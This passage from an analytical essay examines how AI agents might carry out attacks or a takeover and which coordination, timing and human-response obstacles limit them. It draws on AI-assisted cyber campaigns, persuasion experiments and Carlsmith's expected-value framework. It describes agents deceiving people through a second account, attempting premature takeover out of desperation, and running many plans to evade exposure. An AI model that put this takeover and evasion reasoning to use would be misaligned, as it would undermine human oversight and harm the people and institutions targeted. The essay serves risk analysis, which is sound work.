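A group can also pass on false reassurance, which the agent was trying to spread with its second account. People may each assume that somebody else has reported the problem, or argue about it until it is too late. An attacker can hope for these failures but would have difficulty testing for them beforehand, because strangers in a rehearsal won't trust and interrupt one another the way a particular group of colleagues does.

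Whether success on average is enough depends on how many people have to agree, as it did for the swarm and the team of specialists. If 48 per cent of people did what the AI asked, the same as the share of opponents it won over, all five members of a group would agree only 2.5 per cent of the time, but at least one would agree 96 per cent of the time.

Now add the possibility of a report. Suppose each person an agent approaches agrees to help with probability $p$, reports the approach with probability $r$, and otherwise ignores it. The agent goes on to new people until somebody agrees or somebody reports it. Its chance of getting an agreement first is

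$$\frac{p}{p+r}.$$

With $p$ at 20 per cent and $r$ at 2 per cent, a plan that needs one helper has a 91 per cent chance of recruiting one before the first report. A plan that needs 20 helpers, recruited one after another, has a 15 per cent chance of getting them all before the first report. That chance rises to 38 per cent if the agent becomes twice as persuasive or people become half as likely to report.

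Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments provide evidence about $p$ but did not measure $r$. The two may also rise together, since a persuader who presses harder may win over some people and alarm others. In the AISI incident, the agent's second account made Demir doubt himself, but the argument also gave him a reason to test the code again.

An attacker who acts quickly may not have to predict how people will respond. The agents in AISI's tests were active for up to three days before the security team noticed, and an attacker who finishes in an afternoon doesn't need to predict what people will decide the following week. Speed is most useful for a bounded attack that needs few helpers, and much less useful for a takeover, which also has to survive the response.

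Lasting control would also require people to stay persuaded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An AI could talk to the same people repeatedly, but nobody has yet tested whether that would sustain the effect or whether people would eventually stop listening.

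## How much of the danger depends on the uncheckable part

Coordination, timing and people's reactions can each make a plan fail even when all its tools work. To compare their effect with that of the tools, we need a way to decide how much of a failure to attribute to each step when every step has to succeed.

### Counting halvings

The plan with 20 checkable steps and five uncheckable ones had a 2.0 per cent chance of success without checks. One way to compare the two groups is to calculate how much that chance would rise if every step in a group were certain to work. The result depends on the order, because the group perfected second accounts for most of the rise either way. Perfecting the checkable steps first adds 15 percentage points, and then perfecting the uncheckable ones adds 83. In the opposite order, the uncheckable steps add 10 points and the checkable ones add 88.

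Logarithms avoid this because they turn multiplication into addition. If a plan works with probability $P = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$, then

$$\ln P = \ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \cdots + \ln p_n, \qquad \text{share of step } i = \frac{\ln p_i}{\ln P}.$$

In effect, this counts how many times each group of steps halves the plan's chance of success. The 20 checkable steps halve it 3.0 times and the five uncheckable steps 2.6 times, so the uncheckable steps account for 46 per cent of the halvings. With perfect checks and up to three tries, the checkable steps halve it only 0.03 times. The uncheckable steps still halve it 2.6 times, which is now 99 per cent of the total.

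Better checking has moved the bottleneck to the uncheckable part of the plan without making that part any harder. Even if that part accounts for most of the remaining difficulty, the plan won't necessarily be likely to fail. If every checkable step always works and the one uncheckable step works 95 per cent of the time, that step accounts for all of the remaining difficulty, but the plan still works 19 times in 20. The claim that nearly all the remaining difficulty is in the uncheckable part may therefore be true without giving any reason to feel safe.

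When an attacker has good checks, defending an uncheckable step prevents more attacks than defending a checkable one. Suppose a company trains its staff to confirm unusual requests by phone, and this halves an attacker's chance of succeeding at one uncheckable step. The chance that the whole attack succeeds also halves. It falls from 2.0 to 1.0 per cent for an attacker without checks, which prevents one successful attack per hundred attempts, and from 16.5 to 8.2 per cent for an attacker with good checks, which prevents about eight. If the company instead halves the chance of success at one checkable step, the attacker with good checks can try that step again, so the overall chance falls only from 16.5 to 13.7 per cent.

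The calculation assumes a single chain of steps, and if the steps aren't independent, the shares can change with their order. It is of little use for assessing an attacker who has a thousand targets and doesn't care which one falls, or a group already skilled at the uncheckable part. Much of the disagreement about how much protection the uncheckable part provides comes from people having different attackers in mind.

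### Experiments that give a takeover away

titotal, a computational physicist who writes sceptically about AI doom, thinks that the difficulty of the task is a major protection against takeover. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal writes that all plans for world domination "will involve incomputable steps". This doesn't mean incomputable in the mathematical sense. One of titotal's examples is a calculation that is much too large, the exact solution of the Schrödinger equation, which would need more memory than there are atoms in the universe for a system of even a few atoms. Another is a problem with too little information, such as guessing someone's password on the first try from a record of their chats.

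The way to deal with such a step is trial and error. titotal's conclusion is therefore weaker than the phrase suggests. Experiments make a takeover slower, leave more room for bad luck, and give people a chance to notice. The argument depends on secrecy at least as much as on computing.

Readers of the post objected to both parts. One pointed out that chess programs beat people even though nobody can solve chess exactly. People also deal with intractable problems all the time, because an approximate answer is usually enough. This is a good reply to the problem of size, but a weaker one to the problem of missing information, because chess players can see the whole board. Another objection was that experiments might delay an AI by only a few months, and that the monitoring titotal relies on did not exist. Some monitoring now exists, though AISI's security team took about three days to notice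 its agents' activity in July 2026.

The history of weapons programmes is better evidence that combining the subtasks can be a serious obstacle. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several state programmes and one run by a cult. She argued that organisation and management explain their results much better than access to materials and written knowledge. Much of the necessary skill was never written down, and specialists passed it on only by working together for a long time. Managers hampered this by keeping teams apart for secrecy, and political interference and rivalry also did damage.

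Poor organisation held these programmes back even though they had money, trained staff and, in most cases, government support. But their failures can't be cleanly divided between the subtasks and the work of combining them. When a badly managed laboratory fails at a technical step, the calculation above counts this as a technical failure, although the cause was the management. The largest state programmes also did eventually produce weapons, so enough time and money can overcome poor organisation.

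It is unclear how much of this applies to AI agents. Copies of one model don't need to work side by side for years to learn what the others know, which removes one of the main difficulties Ouagrham-Gormley describes. They still need people to do laboratory work, and the trial with novices suggests that people don't easily gain manual skill from good written advice. The conflict between secrecy and learning probably applies to agents too. The agents in the Hugging Face incident pooled their discoveries on a shared board, which gave investigators a record of what they had done.

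titotal doesn't extend the argument to smaller harms. The post describes malicious people as much more of a threat than a rogue AI, and accepts that a great deal of death and destruction may come before AI is safe. So even if titotal is right about takeover, the glue may give little protection against a bounded attack.

### One success among many tries

A thief who tries every door on a street hardly needs a plan. If each door has a one in a thousand chance of opening and the thief can try 10,000 doors, about ten will open. If success required more of the uncheckable work that joins the subtasks, that number would fall, but not necessarily to zero. For example, if each attempt also depended on a condition that holds only half the time, about five doors would open.

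Software lets attackers carry out this kind of attack with few resources, and Google's reports on criminals and spies who use AI show how quickly such attacks changed during 2026. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at reconnaissance, writing malware and similar tasks. By May, the group was describing a move to "industrial-scale application" of generative models. That month, Google also announced that it had discovered an attacker's preparations for a wide-scale attack and may have prevented it.

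Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that, as of the September edition, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. But Google had investigated a case from the spring in which an attacker used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The agents handled the scanning and fixed problems as they arose, and the attacker obtained thousands of credentials.

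On 16 November, Google reported that attackers had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. Their system searched software updates for signs of the flaws being fixed, wrote attacks on those flaws and launched them.

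Google's finding is narrower than some of the coverage suggests. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an intrusion in which AI carried out every stage without human involvement. Google's own statement covers only finding a flaw and exploiting it. A person had set the system up and given it access to AI models, and the choice of victims suggests that somebody was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* adds that the system targeted flaws that vendors had already fixed, that Google did not give the number of victims, and that it did not establish that an AI-written attack had produced the stolen data on the server. Google also sells defences against such attacks.

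A campaign that the security company GreyNoise reported in September is better documented, though people played a larger part in it. Hundreds of AI agents attacked one kind of print-management server, and NDTV reports GreyNoise's count of 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in just under four hours and, once the wider campaign began, broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The attacker took login details from 280 victims and more sensitive secrets from 147. Failing to get those secrets from the other 248 organisations hardly mattered to the attacker.

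This kind of attack relies on the reply's second premise more than on the third. The agent learns whether an attempt works by making it, and a failure barely sets it back because it can move on to another target. Few of the steps have to fit together, and no particular person has to cooperate.

Attackers also save effort on secrecy. Google says these systems "trade stealth for velocity", and the traces they leave make them easier to catch. That may not help the organisations compromised in the first 26 seconds, but it helps those the attacker would have reached the following week. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about one of these tools, which attackers had been using since at least August. People can therefore still respond to mass attacks, but only after a delay, and Google expects later systems to be stealthier.

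Repeated attempts also cost money, and Google describes the cost of good models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers. Some attackers avoid paying by breaking into other people's cloud accounts and using their AI services. According to Help Net Security, this has cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day and, in the worst cases, a total of $1 million.

There is also evidence that people don't always run easy checks. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared online. Most didn't work, and Otto reports that they were probably AI-generated, but defenders still had to test each one. Attacks that don't work can therefore still help attackers by taking up defenders' time.

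### People who already have the glue

An AI doesn't need to coordinate a long operation if the people using it can do so. The clearest known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and called GTG-1002. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes how a skilled team divided the work with Anthropic's model:

- The model supported reconnaissance, the writing of attacks, planning how to move through a network, and handling the data.
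- The operators chose the targets, verified results and made the key decisions.

The operators routinely checked the model's output. They needed to, because some of the flaws it reported did not exist and it misdescribed some of the data it had found. People were therefore supplying some of the verification as well as the judgement about the open world.

Anthropic instead emphasises that an AI agent orchestrated the techniques used in the campaign. It gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as others it considers a medium risk. The two accounts are compatible if "orchestrate" means deciding which technique comes next, because software can do that while a person still decides whom to attack and whether a surprising result is real. Software can probably do more of the coordination now. Irregular wrote at the time that long chains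 of steps were an effective barrier for models, but its later tests, in which GPT-6 Astra completed 59 per cent of the scenarios, show that this barrier has weakened.

Even if the boundary between checkable and uncheckable subtasks hadn't moved, better work on the checkable ones would matter a great deal to people who are good at the rest. In the 25-step plan, for example, one group might succeed at each uncheckable step 95 per cent of the time and another 45 per cent.

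| Group | Without checks | With checks and three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Good at the glue (95%) | 9.4% | 75.8% |
| Bad at the glue (45%) | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Checks make both groups about eight times as likely to succeed, but the competent group gains 66 percentage points and the incompetent group gains less than two. The danger from checkable subtasks therefore depends heavily on how many people can already run a secret operation and lack only technical skill. Irregular points out that a shortage of technical skill used to limit the most advanced attacks. That limit has weakened, since the best models' scores on Cybench, a public test of hacking ability, rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025.

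Experienced groups are also adding AI to skills they already have. Help Net Security describes a suspected North Korean group that used fake recruiters with AI-generated photographs to trick people at cryptocurrency organisations into running harmful code. North Korean operatives posed as job applicants long before they could use AI to write applications.

Relying on people makes a plan vulnerable because they quarrel, leak information, get arrested and change their minds. A group that rents its model from a company also depends on that company not noticing, and Anthropic noticed and disrupted GTG-1002. People will also knowingly do the work of connecting the subtasks only for goals they share. Many groups want money or secrets, but an AI that wanted power for itself would have to find helpers who agreed with it or didn't understand what they were helping with.

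### Choosing an easier plan, or a thousand plans

An agent may also be able to avoid the uncheckable part by choosing its plan well. If it is trying to get money, it can choose a theft that needs no accomplices over one that needs three. This helps most when the goal is vague. An agent that will take any money from anyone has many more plans to choose from than one that needs a particular official to sign a particular document.

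However, choosing from many plans the one that appears to need the least glue between subtasks favours plans that look simple only because the agent has overlooked conditions they depend on. Similarly, the best-looking of 20 forecasts tends to be too optimistic.

One participant in an online discussion of AI takeover suggested that an agent might not have to choose at all. Human chess players seem to have a couple of plans and stick to them, whereas chess programs appear to change plans constantly. People need a simple strategy because they have to coordinate around it. An AI has far more working memory, so its plan "could be 1000 plans at once". (The participant admitted to not playing chess, and was thinking of fairly weak AIs that might still be dangerous.)

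Another user replied that this assumes planning is especially easy for language-model agents. They may be bad at medium-term planning and at recovering when a plan goes wrong, so the first agents that can do serious harm might plan less than people do. In Zero Energy, models found their own route through a hardened network, which weakens this reply for intrusion, but not much for plans that depend on people.

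Planning may not be the main difficulty in carrying out a thousand plans, because exposure through any one of them could end the rest. Suppose each plan has a one in a thousand chance of success. If the plans are independent, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent. But if each plan also has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the agent, and exposure ends all the others, the agent has only about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding before it is exposed.

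A participant imagining a much stronger AI argued that separate plans to take over separate countries would hardly interfere with each other. That seems right for the steps inside each country, but news of a failed coup would quickly reach other countries. Carrying out all the plans at once would leave less time for warnings, but it would also turn a thousand loosely connected plans into one plan with very strict timing.

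### Confidence to try

Everything so far has been about whether a plan would work. Checks also affect whether anyone attempts it, and this is a separate source of danger. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists what would have to be true for an AI to make a rational attempt at takeover:

- **Ability to plan.** It can search for plans, choose among them and carry them out, and its behaviour in this case comes from such planning. It keeps to a plan for long enough to finish it, and takeover is among the plans it considers.
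- **Suitable goals.** It wants to bring about some outcome in the world, and cares about a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful.
- **Incentives.** Its best plan for takeover looks better to it than its best harmless alternative.

The AI's incentives depend on how satisfied it is with the harmless alternative, how much it values what it would get from success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it thinks success is, and how much it dislikes a failed attempt.

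Carlsmith treats the decision as roughly one of expected value, and we can write a simple version of it. Let $B$ be the value of the best harmless alternative, $S$ the value of a successful takeover after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes doing to get there, and $F$ the value of a failed attempt. If the AI believes that its chance of success is $q$, it will try when

$$qS + (1-q)F > B, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{B-F}{S-F}.$$

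With $S = 100$, $F = 0$ and $B = 60$, it has to believe its chance is above 60 per cent.

An agent that judges the 25-step plan correctly will see a 16.5 per cent chance of success and not attempt it. But suppose the agent accepts the reply's third premise too readily. It mistakes the 98 per cent chance that all its checkable steps will pass for the chance that the plan will work, and goes ahead. This mistake about composition makes the agent much more likely to attempt the plan, which will still fail about five times in six.

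A failed plan can still do harm. An agent that tries to take control of a hospital's records and fails may leave them unreadable. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that the AI's estimates are reasonably accurate, but allows that this assumption can be dropped. There is good reason to drop it for current agents. In July, the agent whose code a maintainer refused had mistaken a real project for part of its test, and the model in GTG-1002 reported flaws that weren't there. A person who would never have attempted an attack without help may likewise become overconfident after watching an AI produce software that passes every test.

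Better judgement would prevent many of these failures, but it would also prevent the warnings that failed attacks give people. titotal expects early AIs to attack before they are ready and lose. Such "warning shots" would lead people to watch AI systems more closely, which would make a later takeover harder. An agent with accurate estimates would instead wait until it was ready.

An AI needn't be foolish to make one of these premature attacks, because trying can be worthwhile even if it knows that it will probably fail. One reader of titotal's post doubted that the attacks will happen at all, on the grounds that an AI clever enough to want power would also see that it would lose. titotal's explanation is desperation, since an AI that expects a stronger rival to replace it soon has little to lose by trying. In the formula, if $B$ falls from 60 to 10, a 16.5 per cent chance of success is enough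 to justify an attempt.

The glue also affects how much an AI gains from success. Carlsmith notes that if an AI needs help from AIs with different values to take over, it can expect a smaller share of power afterwards. If this need for coordination lowers $S$ from 100 to 50 while $B$ stays at 60, the AI does better by not attempting a takeover, even if it would certainly succeed.

None of this applies if takeover is easy. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for worrying about AI assumes systems so powerful that they could take over by many different routes, with a very high chance of success. For these systems, and for those in Greenblatt's scenario, the uncheckable work of joining the subtasks is not much of an obstacle. Whether a weaker system would attempt takeover depends on trade-offs that its technical skill doesn't determine.

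### How much glue different goals need

Influence campaigns show why it helps to separate the kinds of glue. Help Net Security reports that a contractor was building a platform to run more than 100,000 social media accounts, and that operators of another platform told AI models to add deliberate typing errors so that posts would look human. An operator can easily count accounts and posts, but can't check before the campaign runs whether it will change anyone's mind, which is its purpose. An espionage operation, by contrast, can usually wait for a good moment but has to stay unnoticed for months.

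The ratings below are rough judgements about typical cases. For goals near the top of the table, good checks on individual steps may be most of what an attacker lacks. For goals lower down, an attacker with good checks would still mainly face the difficulties in the right-hand columns.

| Goal | Coordination | Timing | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from any of many interchangeable victims | Low: each attempt stands alone | Low: speed helps, but no single moment matters | Low at first, then rising as warnings spread |
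| Theft from one chosen organisation | Moderate: the steps must fit one system | Moderate: access may lapse | Moderate to high: staff may notice, and a bank may reverse the payment |
| Long-term espionage | Moderate: the attacker must keep track of a changing network | Low: the attacker can wait | High: nobody must notice for months |
| Influence campaign | Moderate: accounts must seem independent | Moderate: elections and news set the dates | Very high: the response is the goal |
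| Secret weapons programme | High: specialists must share skills without exposing the project | Low to moderate | High: staff may talk or leave, and outsiders may investigate |
| Disruption of many services at once | High: separate attacks must all be ready together | Very high: an early attack warns the other targets | High: people repair systems and find substitutes |
| Lasting takeover | Very high: control must extend across many institutions | Very high at the start, with no end date afterwards | Very high: people keep responding for as long as it lasts |
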